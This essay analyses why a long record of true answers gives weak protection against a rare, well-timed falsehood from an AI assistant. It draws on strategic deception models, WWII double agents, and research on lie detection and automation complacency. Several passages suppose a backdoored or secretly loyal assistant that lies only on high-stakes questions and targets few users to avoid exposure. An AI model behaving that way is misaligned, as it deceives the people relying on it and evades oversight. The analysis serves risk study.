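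In Axelrod and Iliev's example, a die roll from 1 to 6 sets the stakes, w is 0.9, persistence is 0.8 and stealth is 0.4. With a threshold of 3, the chance of acting is 2/3 and the average gain is 4.5, so V = 3/(0.28 + 0.24), or 5.77. The middle column below shows the value for every threshold. They also describe a world where the six possible stakes are 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, which they consider closer to international affairs, where the most important events matter far more than typical ones. The last column shows the formula's results for those stakes.

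| Act on a roll of | Value with stakes 1 to 6 | Value with stakes 1 to 32 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 5.47 | 16.4 |
| 2 or more | 5.75 | 17.8 |
| 3 or more | **5.77** | 19.2 |
| 4 or more | 5.43 | **20.3** |
| 5 or more | 4.58 | 20.0 |
| 6 | 2.94 | 15.7 |

When a few events matter far more than the rest, it is better to wait longer. Higher persistence also favours waiting, because the resource will probably still be there later. Higher stealth favours using the resource sooner. If stealth in the example rises to 0.8, the same as persistence, using the resource adds no risk of losing it, and the best policy is to use it every time.

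A strategic liar keeps falsehoods rare because somebody might catch them. Suppose 499 in 500 of the questions an assistant answers have stakes of 1 and the other has stakes of 1,000. Later gains count as much as earlier ones, and the scheme has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being exposed at each question even if the assistant never lies. If each lie has a 50% chance of exposing the scheme, lying on every question is worth about 6 to whoever is behind it, and lying only on the important ones is worth about 1,800. If lies added no risk, lying every time would be worth about 30,000 and lying only on the important questions about 20,000. The second strategy is better once each lie adds more than about 1 in 20,000 to the chance of exposure. If users never checked anything, the liar would have much less reason to hold back.

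Axelrod and Iliev warn, based on their model, that defenders should not judge their vulnerability by what happens when the stakes are low or moderate, because an attacker may be waiting for something bigger. A year of correct recipes and travel plans from an AI assistant is the same kind of low-stakes record.

Attackers don't always wait as long as would be best for them under the model. In 2010 China, which then supplied 97% of the world's rare earth exports, halted those exports while Japan was holding a Chinese fishing captain. Japan released the captain within three days, but Japan, the United States and others then invested in production elsewhere, so China could not use the same pressure again. Axelrod and Iliev think China would have done better to wait for higher stakes. An AI assistant's users might be lucky in the same way if whoever planted a falsehood used it early on something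 minor.

### The British double agents

The best historical case, which Axelrod used, is the Double Cross network of the Second World War. British intelligence controlled the agents, whom Germany believed to be its own spies. The network grew to more than a hundred agents, according to *Double Agent SNOW*, a study of its first member. To keep German trust, the agents had to send a lot of true information. Their British handlers preferred facts that were harmless, that the Germans could find out anyway, or that would arrive too late to be useful.

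The most famous of these agents was Juan Pujol García, codenamed GARBO. In the early hours of 6 June 1944, the British had him send a warning of the Normandy landings, timed too late to help the defenders. Three days later he reported that Normandy was a diversion and that the main attack would come near Calais. Germany kept strong forces around Calais for weeks. GARBO was only part of the deception, which also included a fake invasion army in the Thames Estuary. Crawford treats the fake army as a message in a game between the two sides, one that the Germans could have dismissed as easily faked.

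A German officer who compared GARBO's earlier reports with events would have found a strong record. But he could not have told from it whether GARBO was a loyal spy or a double agent saving himself for the invasion, since either would have produced such a record. He should have been more careful with a message about where the Allies would land, because no other message in the war was likely to be worth more to an enemy. Axelrod suggests that leaders tend to be overconfident about predicting their opponents just when the stakes become large.

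Comparing sources did not help the Germans either, because the British controlled practically all of their agents in Britain and could make the reports agree. But controlling so many agents was also risky. *Double Agent SNOW* notes that poor separation between agents meant that any one of them could have compromised many others, and SNOW's own loyalties remain uncertain.

Double Cross shows that a long record of telling the truth can be used to support a single large deception. We can't tell from it how often this works, because historians write much more about deceptions that decided battles than about those that had little effect.

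### How far does this carry over to an AI assistant?

How well Sobel's model fits depends first on how the falsehood got into the assistant. A company that controls hidden instructions can keep the assistant honest for a year and change the instructions on the day it matters, much as Sobel's enemy would. A model with aims of its own might do something similar, if it could recognise an important moment. But a false fact planted in training data comes out whenever someone asks the right question, whether that is a cardiologist about to prescribe or a schoolchild doing homework. A backdoor may follow a condition that somebody chose in advance, but nobody can adjust it later. For these fixed falsehoods, the sampling arithmetic is the better guide, provided that the testers' questions include one that triggers the falsehood.

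To build a spy's record, the British also had to give true information to an enemy at war. Someone who alters an existing assistant sacrifices nothing by letting it give good answers, because the developer has already done the work of making them good, and they attract users. A clean record is therefore even weaker evidence of good intent for an assistant than it was for a spy.

Unlike Sobel's receiver, who learns the truth after every round, many users never find out whether an answer was true. A patient whose condition worsens may blame the illness, and someone with a bad contract may not discover the problem for years. In Axelrod and Iliev's terms, such a falsehood has high stealth, which would favour using it more often and for smaller gains.

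A large number of users, however, makes lying much riskier. One model may serve millions of people, so a single exposure can damage its credibility everywhere, just as one careless agent might have exposed the whole British network. Suppose each person who receives the false answer has a 1 in 10,000 chance of exposing it publicly. With one recipient, the falsehood stays hidden 99.99% of the time. With 10,000 it stays hidden 37% of the time, and with 50,000 less than 1%. Users can also compare answers with one another, which German case officers could not usefully do. But copies of the same altered model will agree, just as Britain's agents did. A liar who thinks ahead would therefore target very few people, which protects the general public to some extent but leaves a minister or a company's head of security more exposed.

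Being caught in a falsehood may also harm an assistant less than it harms a spy. In Sobel's game, a false report proves that the sender is an enemy because friends never err, but even honest assistants make mistakes. If an honest assistant gives 1 false answer in 1,000 and a compromised one gives 2, a single false answer only doubles the odds that the assistant is compromised. Most users would reasonably assume it was an ordinary mistake, and the developer could say so in good faith.

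How long a backdoor would last is harder to estimate. Of the auditors described earlier, those who knew only that a model might be secretly loyal to somebody failed to find the loyalty. This suggests that an unused backdoor could last as long as the model. But developers often replace models within months, and a replacement may not contain the backdoor. A shorter life lowers the threshold for using the backdoor, so an attacker who can choose when to act would act sooner and for a smaller gain.

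People often try an assistant on small matters before they trust it with large ones. *Starting small to communicate* (Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay, 2020) gives theoretical support for this. It studies a repeated game of advice in which the receiver privately knows how far the two sides' interests conflict, and finds that the stakes should rise over time when the potential conflict is large. But the receiver is the one with something to hide in this game, so the result doesn't transfer directly to a suspect adviser. A patient enemy would pass most small tests. Axelrod mentions a different remedy from arms control, where negotiators can sometimes divide a treaty into stages with similar stakes, so that no stage gives either side an unusually good opportunity to cheat. A user can't do the same, because a question about mixing heart drugs will always matter more than one about dinner.

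Greater trust can make betrayal more tempting. *Trusting a Double Agent* (2021) models a game between an agent and two rival intelligence organisations. The more one organisation trusts the agent, the more inclined the agent is to side against it, because the agent can gain an advantage only at the expense of someone who trusts it. The nearest parallel is a company or government that could change an AI assistant's instructions after millions of people had come to depend on the assistant. If the company's or government's interests conflicted with those of users, it would gain more from the change as their trust grew.

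Galiani and Mettola La Giglia (2026) reach a more hopeful result in *Le Bureau des Légendes*. They model a mole whom two rival agencies both coerce into working for them. The arrangement lasts only while both agencies' beliefs stay within the range that makes the mole worth keeping, which the economists call a corridor of survival. It always collapses eventually, because the agencies keep learning from what the mole does, the risk of exposure accumulates, and cooperation unravels as the fixed final date approaches. The expected duration falls exponentially as the number of rival agencies grows.

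An assistant that secretly serves someone other than its user is like a mole in some ways, and its risk of exposure accumulates similarly. The other forces are weaker. Users see less of an assistant than an agency sees of its own mole, there may be no known final date, and having millions of separate users is different from facing demands from several rival agencies. A deception can also last a long time before it collapses. With a 1% chance of exposure each month, it has an 89% chance of lasting a year and a 55% chance of lasting five, but the false answer about the painkiller only has to go undetected until the patient takes the drug.

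## How well do people spot lies mixed into mostly true communication?

Unlike the receiver in Sobel's game, real listeners make reasoning mistakes and don't learn the truth after every round. Psychologists have spent decades measuring how well people detect lies told by other people. Very little of this research involves AI assistants, so applying it to them is an inference.

### Lie detection in the laboratory

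The standard figures come from *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006), a meta-analysis that pooled results from 206 documents. In these studies, 24,483 people tried to tell lies from truths without training or equipment. On average, they judged 54% of statements correctly, where guessing would have given 50%. They recognised 47% of the lies and 61% of the truths.

In a typical study, 41 people each judged 16 strangers, who spoke for a little under a minute. Accuracy varied surprisingly little. Fewer than one in seven groups of judges averaged above 60%, and the best group reached 73%. Groups that caught more lies also tended to doubt more truths, so the groups differed more in suspicion than in skill.

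These judges doubted 47% of the lies and 39% of the truths. By the measures in the first section, d′ is about 0.2, and each doubt multiplies the odds of a lie by about 1.2, roughly the same as in the pooled data on AI advice. Evidence this weak is of little use when lies are rare.

Timothy Levine, a communication researcher, argues in *Deception and Deception Detection* that people detect lies slightly better than chance because a few people lie so badly that they give themselves away. For most people, seeming honest is unrelated to being honest. An AI assistant's written answer has no nervous voice or shifting eyes, so its users may lack even this small advantage.

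Asking questions helps people detect lies less than one might expect. Hazra and Majumder (2023), in *To Tell The Truth*, studied 150 rounds of a 1950s American television game in which three contestants claimed to be the same person. Four judges heard a sworn statement about the real one and then questioned all three. The judges knew two were impostors but picked the right person only 41.3% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Levine describes a "probing effect", in which people who see a speaker being questioned become more likely to believe the speaker but no more accurate at telling lies from truth. However, questions chosen to draw out checkable information can improve accuracy.

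### Why people believe by default

According to Levine's *Truth Default Theory (TDT)*, people usually believe what others tell them without considering whether they should. The related term "truth bias" means the tendency to believe statements whether or not they are true. Levine once attributed this tendency to lazy thinking but now considers it useful, because most people are honest most of the time and conversation would break down if listeners doubted everything.

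A listener keeps believing until something prompts doubt. According to *The Brunswik Lens Model*, an article on deception and autism, a trigger such as a suspicious cue makes the listener examine the statement. If the evidence passes a threshold, the listener concludes that the statement is a lie. Otherwise the listener goes back to believing.

In *How Information on a Motive to Lie Influences CBCA-Based Ratings*, participants judged three statements about sexual harassment. Most of those given no further information believed all three. Those told of a possible motive to lie were less inclined to believe a statement, except when it was of high quality. People might likewise believe a fluent, detailed answer from an AI assistant despite knowing of a possible motive to lie, but this experiment did not test AI answers.

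The theory also suggests that the 47% figure is too high for everyday life. Laboratory judges know that some speakers are lying and must give a verdict on every statement. A person who asks an assistant about a painkiller gets no such warning, and nobody asks them to judge the answer. Levine reports that outside the laboratory, people discover most lies afterwards, through a confession or other evidence, so this person might not discover a false answer until after taking the drug.

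### How the mix of lies and truths changes the score

Of the 384 groups of judges in Bond and DePaulo's analysis, 343 saw equal numbers of lies and truths. This even split matters because people are better at recognising truths. Levine and Hee Sun Park expressed the effect in a formula:

Overall accuracy = (share of truths × accuracy on truths) + (share of lies × accuracy on lies)

The table applies it to Bond and DePaulo's averages and to someone who believes everything.

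| Share of statements that are lies | Average judge's overall accuracy | Accuracy of someone who believes everything |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 54% | 50% |
| 1 in 20 | about 60% | 95% |
| 1 in 500 | about 61% | 99.8% |

As lies become rarer, the average judge's overall accuracy rises, even though the judge still catches 47% of them. When lies are rare, someone who believes everything easily outscores the judge while catching no lies at all. Overall accuracy is therefore almost no guide to how well people are protected against rare lies.

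Levine, Clare and colleagues (2014), in *The Effects of Truth-Lie Base Rate on Interactive Deception Detection Accuracy*, tested the formula in three experiments with 120, 205 and 243 people. As the formula predicts, accuracy changed linearly with the share of statements that were true. This held for strangers and acquaintances, and for people who took part in the conversation or only watched.

According to *Base Rates, Deception Detection, and Deception Theory*, supporters of a rival account, interpersonal deception theory, hold that listeners are sensitive to whether a speaker is lying, whereas Levine's side thinks truth bias makes listeners insensitive to it. The straight-line results favour Levine's view. But the formula assumes that people catch the same share of lies however rare the lies are, and research on monitoring tasks gives reason to doubt that.

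### Lies inside true accounts

Most of these studies treat a statement as either a truth or a lie, but many liars describe something that happened and change part of it. To collect accounts like this, Loconte and Kleinberg (2025), in *When lies are mostly truthful*, asked 1,042 people to write truthfully about an event from the past two years, such as a job interview or a car accident, and then write another version with lies that would benefit them.

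One participant described a driver who ignored a stop sign and hit the participant's car. In the deceptive version, meant to support a larger claim for damage, the participant's mother had badly hurt her leg. Both versions included the traffic, the dog and the stop sign.

The writers then marked their own lies. The collection contains 2,084 statements. Lies made up a median of 29% of the words in the deceptive ones. Many of the lies came from the writers' own experience, which helps explain why the two versions differed so little in language.

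Loconte and Kleinberg trained several language models to sort the deceptive accounts from the truthful ones. The best was right 64% of the time. A model that had scored 79% on earlier collections of lies scored only 56% on this one. The deceptive accounts that the best model classified correctly contained 5.3 lies on average, compared with 4.4 in those it missed.

If that trend continued, a single lie in a long, truthful text would be even harder to detect. But 29% is far higher than 1 answer in 500, and no people judged the accounts in the study, so the results don't show how well human readers would do. The models' task was also easier than the one an assistant's user faces, because they only had to decide whether an account contained lies, not find them.

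Loconte and Kleinberg describe an earlier study in which comparing a suspect part of a statement with a truthful part of the same statement did not improve lie detection. A long run of truthful answers from an AI may therefore not help a user spot a false one by comparison.

### Rare lies between allies

The board game Diplomacy provides a record of lies that players told for their own reasons. Seven players each control a European power, negotiate in private, and then reveal their moves at the same time. Players need allies to make progress, but only one can win, so alliances tend to end in betrayal. As with the double agents, an honest message can help set up a later lie.

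In *It Takes Two to Lie*, Peskov, Cheng and colleagues (2020) asked Diplomacy players to mark whether each message they sent was true and whether they believed each message they received. The 12 games produced 17,289 messages. Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Should I Trust You?*, count 842 of them (about 5%) as lies. In one exchange, Russia told Turkey that it would move an army into Galicia and asked for support there, in a message Russia had marked as a lie. Turkey replied that it didn't mind helping.

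Peskov and colleagues found that a computer model could predict lies nearly as well as the players could. That was a low standard, since Wongkamjan and colleagues list the model as catching only 17% of the lies.

A later study, *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024), lets us calculate how many lies the players themselves caught. It covered 24 games between people and Cicero, an AI player built by Meta. Players knew they would face an AI, but not which opponents it controlled. They suspected lies in 1,005 of the 6,960 messages they received from Cicero (14.4%) and 162 of the 2,276 from other people (7.1%).

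Senders marked 45 of the messages between people as lies, and recipients correctly identified five of them, or 11%. The study reports this as 0.2% because it divides the five by all 2,276 messages between people. Lies made up 2% of those messages. The study gives 0.6% because it divides the 45 lies by everything people sent, including their messages to Cicero.

| Messages between people | Recipient suspected a lie | Recipient did not |
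|---|---|---|
| Sender marked it as a lie | 5 | 40 |
| Sender did not | 157 | 2,074 |

These players suspected 11% of the lies and 7% of the other messages. Only five of their 162 suspicions, about 3%, were right. If they had suspected messages at random, about three would have been right, so five is not clear evidence of skill.

The players caught a much smaller share of lies than Bond and DePaulo's judges did, but they may have been just as good at telling lies from truths. Their d′ is about 0.25, close to the laboratory figure, although this is a rough estimate based on only 45 lies. Their threshold for calling a message a lie, c, was much higher, at about 1.3 compared with 0.2 in the laboratory. They accepted nearly every message as true, even in a game famous for betrayal. Haste may explain some of this, since they had ten minutes per turn to negotiate, plan and label every message.

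Players were also more suspicious of Cicero than its behaviour seems to justify. They doubted Cicero twice as often as they doubted one another, but a program that compared promises with moves found broken promises in 0.76% of Cicero's messages to people and 1.5% of people's messages to one another. The program was crude, and about half of the broken promises it reported were not real. By the end of a game, they were fairly good at recognising which players were Cicero, so they may have been reacting to the kind of speaker rather than the content of the messages.

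Wongkamjan and colleagues (2025) also tested two automatic lie detectors on 1,000 Diplomacy messages, 80 of which were lies. The first, a small language model that judged each message against the state of the board and the sender's likely moves, caught 45.5% of the lies, but fewer than one in ten of its flags were correct. The second also used Cicero's estimates of what each side would gain or lose from a proposal to check whether the offer was too good to be true. Its flags were correct 95% of the time, but it caught only 24% of the lies. It mostly missed lies that contained no specific proposal, because the check requires knowing what an offer is worth.

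### How a single false detail gets through

A Diplomacy player usually can't check a rival's plans, but a listener may already know something that contradicts a false factual claim. Psychologists have found several reasons why people accept such claims anyway.

Repetition makes claims feel truer. In 1977 Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino asked students to rate how likely various statements were to be true, on a scale from 1 to 7, in three sessions two weeks apart. The average rating of statements that appeared in every session rose from 4.2 to 4.6 and then 4.7, while the rating of new statements stayed about the same. Lisa Fazio and colleagues later found that repetition has this effect even on people who have knowledge that contradicts the claim, a finding that *Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) revisits.

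Repetition makes claims more believable, but *Only Half of What I'll Tell You is True* (Jalbert, Schwarz and Newman, 2020) found that this effect is weaker when people expect falsehoods. Users of an AI assistant seldom expect them. But repetition matters less for a rare falsehood from an assistant than for a political rumour, since the user may see the falsehood only once. It would matter more if the assistant repeated the claim throughout a conversation, or if the user read it again elsewhere.

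People also overlook errors that contradict their own knowledge, which psychologists call knowledge neglect. The best-known example is the question of how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. Many people answer "two", although they know that Noah built the ark. In a small experiment by Song and Schwarz (2008), 88% of participants gave this answer when the font was easy to read, and 53% did when it was hard to read. People miss the error because Moses resembles Noah closely enough that a hurried reader doesn't notice the difference. A reader could miss a wrong drug name or a slightly wrong dose for the same reason, even if they could have corrected it when asked directly.

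Learning that a statement was false does not fully remove its influence. Johnson and Seifert (1994) had people read a series of reports about a warehouse fire. They first read that there were paint and gas cylinders in a closet, and later read a correction that the closet had been empty. They still drew on the paint and gas when they answered questions about the fire, for instance to explain the smoke. Lewandowsky, Ecker and colleagues concluded in a 2012 review that in such experiments a retraction at most halves the number of references to the false information, even among people who remember the retraction. A user who learns that an assistant's answer was false may therefore keep reasoning from it.

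### The case that people are hard to fool

Other researchers think this picture makes people look far too gullible. Sperber, Clément and colleagues argue in *Epistemic Vigilance* (2010) that if speakers could easily mislead listeners, listening would do more harm than good, and people would have evolved to stop paying attention to one another. Since communication has lasted, they conclude, humans must have ways of protecting themselves. According to this theory, people compare a claim with what they already believe and consider whether the source is competent and well-meaning. Hugo Mercier, a co-author, later argued in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that people more often err by rejecting good information than by accepting bad information, and that most propaganda and advertising persuades very few people.

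Some experiments support this view. PsyPost's *New research suggests truth has a natural competitive edge over misinformation* reports four experiments in which a large group of people rated truthful and false messages. The truthful messages were more persuasive, and the false ones often made readers believe the claim less. Experiments with news stories also suggest that people have more room to improve at accepting true news than at rejecting false news.

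Laboratory studies also lack most of what a vigilant listener would use to spot lies. Bond and DePaulo left out studies in which the judges already knew the speakers, and only about 12% of their groups had any special incentive to catch lies. The judges had about a minute of a stranger's speech and no way to check it. People also lose nothing if they fail to notice that a question names Moses instead of Noah as the builder of the ark. Someone with money or health at stake would presumably read more carefully, although the television judges, who had an audience watching and time to ask questions, still did only slightly better than chance.

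The two theories partly agree. Levine accepts that people can become suspicious, and Sperber and colleagues don't claim that listeners examine every sentence. They differ over how easily suspicion starts, which probably depends on the situation. Vigilance should work best when listeners know the subject, can see what the speaker stands to gain and have caught the speaker in a lie before. Listeners are likely to believe by default when the claim is plausible, the subject is unfamiliar and the source has no obvious motive. *Automated Trust* (Levine, 2026) applies the truth default to AI, beginning with students who handed in references that an AI had made up.

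Users encounter a rare, targeted falsehood under almost all the conditions that favour belief. The subject is unfamiliar to them, the assistant's earlier answers were good, and they can't see whoever planted the false one. Being vigilant about the source would even work against them, because its track record is excellent.

But vigilance probably limits which falsehoods can succeed. Many patients would question an answer that told them to stop taking their heart drug, because it would contradict their doctor, but a false assurance that a new painkiller is safe to take with the drug would not conflict with anything they knew.

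## Does rarity make falsehoods harder to notice?

People who look for tumours, weapons or faulty gauges tend to miss a larger share of them when they are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Levine and Park's formula assumes that this doesn't happen with lies. If the effect also applies to an assistant's answers, the user with the heart condition is less likely to notice a false answer than someone who often gets them.

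### Rare targets in visual search

In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed that people searching images for a target miss it more often when targets are rare. Participants missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when 1% did. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports these figures and lists later experiments that found the same pattern with letters, driving hazards, luggage scans and skin lesions.

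In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening over nine months, slowly enough that only about 1% of all the scans showed cancer. Six of the 14 radiologists later read the same 100 scans in a laboratory, where half showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% in the laboratory. All six laboratory readers found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, and at least one reader found each of the other eight. So the missed cancers were visible to someone who expected to see cancer. The two settings also differed in other ways, although radiologists would presumably take more care over what seemed to be real patients.

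Few experiments have used targets as rare as 1 in 500. One that did is *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014), in which Mitroff and Biggs studied a game where players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item in luggage. Thirty of these items appeared less than 0.15% of the time, and players spotted them on only 27% of those occasions, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time. The study found a logarithmic relationship, so each tenfold drop in an item's frequency reduced detection by about the same amount.

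With 78 items to look for, a player could find illegal items fairly often and still hardly ever see a particular one. Similarly, a user who regularly catches an assistant's small mistakes could miss a kind of error they have almost never seen. But the rare items may also have been harder to recognise for other reasons, since the game wasn't designed to compare the same items at different frequencies.

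### Do people lose the ability to see rare targets?

People might miss rare targets because they get worse at telling them apart from everything else (a lower d′ in signal detection theory), or because they want more evidence before reporting one (a higher threshold c).

The evidence from visual search mostly supports a higher threshold. In *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, 141 people had a hit rate, corrected for false alarms, of 58% when half the displays contained a target and 40% when one in ten did. They also made fewer false alarms when targets were rare (0.4% versus 2%). These averages imply that d′ hardly changes (about 2.3 with common targets and 2.4 with rare ones), while c rises from about 0.9 to 1.4.

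*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. On average, rarity raised the threshold by 1.8 standard deviations, a very large effect, but did not reliably change d′. The true shift may be smaller, because small studies tended to report the most extreme results and more than half of the eligible comparisons lacked usable data.

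Searchers have a second threshold, which sets how long they look before giving up. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, found that people missed far fewer rare targets when they could correct their responses, which suggests that many misses are hasty. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, which examines inserted test items as a remedy, reports that most other attempts to reduce the effect have been less successful.

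Raising the threshold is often sensible. Suppose a judge wants to keep the total cost of mistakes as low as possible. The judge should then doubt an answer only when the evidence favours falsehood by a factor greater than

β = [(1 − b) / b] × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

where b is the base rate of false answers. With two bell curves of equal width, the corresponding threshold is c = ln β / d′. The table applies this to the user from the first section, whose d′ was about 1.9.

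| Base rate | Cost of a miss | Best threshold, c | False answers doubted | True answers doubted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | Same as a false alarm | 0 | 83% | 17% |
| 1 in 500 | Same as a false alarm | 3.3 | 1% | about 0.001% |
| 1 in 500 | 100 times a false alarm | 0.8 | 54% | 4% |

When missing a falsehood is no worse than doubting a true answer, this user does best with a threshold for suspicion that lets 99% of the rare falsehoods through. That is reasonable for film recommendations, but the user should be much more suspicious with drug questions, where missing a falsehood is far worse than a needless doubt. A user may settle on one threshold from hundreds of minor questions and keep it for a serious one.

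### Rare malicious emails

Checking an X-ray image is very different from checking a written answer. Judging an email is more similar, because the reader has to decide whether a message is what it appears to be.

In *Hacking The Human*, Sawyer and Hancock (2018) had participants handle 300 emails in a simulated clerical job. Malicious emails made up 1%, 5% or 20% of the total. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at 1%, and accuracy fell roughly logarithmically as attacks became rarer, as in the luggage game.

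Sawyer and Hancock call this a "prevalence paradox". An email filter that removes most attacks also makes the user worse at catching the rest. The filter can still be worth having. If users missed a tenth of 60 attacks, six would succeed. If a filter let through only three of the 60, at most three would succeed, even if users missed them all. But an attacker who can get one well-chosen message past the filter is more likely to fool the user, because the user rarely sees such messages.

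The experiment had only 33 participants, all of them students, according to the security company Kaspersky. If they were split evenly across the three conditions, 11 people each saw three malicious emails at the lowest attack rate, so the result for that rate is based on just 33 malicious emails.

Later experiments don't settle the matter. *So Many Phish, So Little Time* (Sarno and Neider, 2021) also found that rarity can hurt performance, but there it made participants less able to tell phishing emails from legitimate ones. In visual search, rarity usually doesn't affect people's ability to tell targets from non-targets. According to *Within-Email Visual Emphasis and Phishing Detection Accuracy*, the experiment's 54 participants each judged 100 emails, of which 5, 25 or 50 were phishing. Performance was close to chance across all of Sarno and Neider's experiments, and participants were overconfident.

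Wei's (2023) master's thesis, *An Exploration of the Low Prevalence Effect During Phising Detection*, tried to replicate the effect with real emails and a larger set of messages. Phishing emails made up 1%, 3%, 5% or 20% of the total. Wei found no significant differences between the groups in misses, threshold or ability to tell phishing emails from legitimate ones. Rarity may still have an effect, since an experiment with very few phishing emails per person can easily miss it. But I put much less weight on the earlier email result than on the visual search result.

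There is better evidence that rarity matters in judgements that aren't searches. In *The low prevalence effect in fingerprint comparison*, people missed 29% of targets when targets made up half the comparisons and 13% when they were more common. Forensic science trainees showed the same pattern as novices. Unlike fingerprint examiners, who have both prints in front of them, people reading an assistant's answer usually have nothing to compare it with.

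### Machines that almost always work

A person using an AI assistant is also in much the same position as a pilot watching an autopilot. Researchers have studied pilots and other operators for decades, and they call it automation complacency when people check an automated system too little because it usually works.

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh produced the first experimental evidence in 1993, in a study described in *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017). People with no pilot training used a flight simulator with three tasks: steering, managing fuel and watching the engine for faults. They caught over 70% of the faults when they did all three tasks by hand, but far fewer when an automated system monitored the engine and they had to catch the faults it missed. The drop disappeared when monitoring the automation was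 their only task.

*Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues, 2019) reports that people were most complacent when a system's reliability was high and constant. People using an assistant that is right 499 times in 500 get almost no reminders that it can fail, unlike operators of a system whose reliability varies, who are reminded periodically. The paper also describes an experiment in which people caught more failures when the automation was less reliable, but even with the least reliable system, they did worse than people who did the whole task by hand.

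In 1996, Molloy and Parasuraman examined a system that failed only once in a session, which is the closest parallel to a single planted falsehood. Fewer people noticed the failure when they had other tasks to do, or when it came late in the session. Experiments like this need many participants because each person supplies only one hit or miss. Measuring a detection rate to within ten percentage points takes about 100 people per condition.

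People seem to miss automation failures more because of inattention than because they can't see the display. In eye-tracking experiments, operators who missed failures had looked at the automated display less often. But people were still complacent when researchers moved the display to the centre of the screen. Gouraud and colleagues describe a similar lapse in the crash of an Eastern Airlines jet, whose crew were so occupied with a cockpit light that they didn't notice the autopilot had disengaged and the plane was slowly descending.

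People usually consult an assistant while doing another task, such as writing a report or packing for a trip, so they resemble the participants with three tasks more than those with one. It is less clear whether someone whose only task was to check the assistant's answers would avoid complacency, because that person would also need some way to check them.

### Why it can be reasonable to stop checking

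Merritt and colleagues note that operators may be acting rationally when they shift their attention from very reliable automation to manual tasks. Some researchers therefore call operators complacent only if they check the automation less often than would be best, regardless of whether they miss a failure.

Suppose that checking an answer takes two minutes and always exposes a falsehood, and that each undetected falsehood wastes ten hours of work on average. If one answer in ten is false, a check saves an average of one hour. If one answer in 500 is false, it saves an average of 72 seconds, less than the two minutes it takes.

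So a user who stops checking is better off on average but has no chance of catching the false answer. The average loss from not checking is small only because the calculation spreads one large loss over 500 answers, while the person who takes the wrong painkiller bears the whole loss.

The user could do better by checking only the answers where a mistake would be serious. A two-minute call to a pharmacist is worthwhile even if the chance of an error is 1 in 500, because the harm could be far greater than ten lost hours. This approach helps most when the user can recognise in advance which answers are serious. A lawyer knows that a filing deadline matters, but someone who asks an assistant to tidy up a long contract may not realise that one changed clause matters more than the rest.

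### Evidence that people are not so complacent

Several findings suggest that people doubt machines more readily than the research on complacency implies. For example, a visible error can badly damage trust. In 2015 Dietvorst and colleagues found that people who had watched an algorithm forecast, and seen it err, were less willing to use it afterwards, even when it had forecast better than a person. Some researchers explain such reactions by a "perfect automation schema", an expectation that machines don't make mistakes. Merritt and colleagues separate this into two parts, high expectations of a machine and the belief that it either works perfectly or not at all. In earlier research, only the second predicted a loss of trust after errors.

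A strong reaction to errors would make lying riskier for whoever is behind an assistant, as in Sobel's game, but only if the user notices the error. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, note that automation's failures on easy tasks hurt trust more than failures on hard ones, because people notice them more. An assistant that miscounts the letters in a word might therefore lose more trust than one that gets a drug interaction wrong. Zhang and colleagues also cite an experiment that found no evidence that people who adjusted their trust as a system's reliability changed were better at identifying its failures.

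People also often follow good automation less than its accuracy warrants. *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025) describes an earlier experiment in which students steered a simulated ship with an aid that was right 87% of the time. They followed its advice 71% of the time, and ended up closer to another ship when they ignored it.

The rules of navigation favour turning right to pass behind another ship, and the students followed 89% of the recommendations to turn right but only 63% of those to turn left. They were more likely to reject advice that went against a rule they knew, even though that advice was often good. A falsehood that agreed with the rule would have raised little suspicion. So people can rely too little on an assistant's answers overall and still accept a false one.

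The third finding is nearly the opposite of the prevalence effect. In 2018 Levari and colleagues asked people to sort items one at a time, such as dots ranging from purple to blue. As blue dots became rare, people began calling some purple dots blue. They lowered their threshold for the rare category instead of raising it.

Feedback seems to explain much of the difference. Caruso and colleagues describe sorting experiments in which people raised their threshold for assigning items to a rare category if they were told the right answer after each judgement, and lowered it if they weren't. In their own analysis, feedback after every trial was associated with a considerably larger prevalence effect than no feedback. People who are told hundreds of times that there was no target learn not to expect one. In experiments on road hazards and cancerous blood cells, withholding feedback removed the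 shift towards missing rare targets but didn't reliably produce the opposite shift.

This matters for assistants because most users rarely learn whether an answer was true, so they may raise their threshold less than laboratory participants who get constant feedback. But the radiologists rarely get immediate feedback in the clinic either, and they still missed more cancers there. They had presumably learned from years of experience how rare cancer is, and users might similarly learn from an assistant's reputation how rare its errors are.

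Even if users came to count more answers as false, they would first doubt borderline cases, such as a rounded figure or a slightly outdated price. A well-made falsehood about a painkiller looks just like a true answer to the user, so it isn't a borderline case.

### From X-rays to sentences

Most of the experiments on rare targets use things that people can recognise if they look properly. People may miss a gun in a scanned suitcase or a warning light in a cockpit, but they usually know what it is when they look straight at it. The false sentence "this painkiller is safe with your heart drug" has no visible sign that it is false, so a patient can read it carefully and still have no reason to doubt it.

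So rarity probably affects whether users look anything up, since a long run of good answers can change that. The automation experiments are the better guide here, because they concern people who had a gauge to look at and stopped looking. Rarity may have little influence on whether users recognise a falsehood while reading, because many couldn't recognise it at any base rate. Sarno and Neider's participants did badly even when half the emails were phishing. But a doctor who already knows the right dose is more like the radiologist, and the prevalence effect could apply quite directly.

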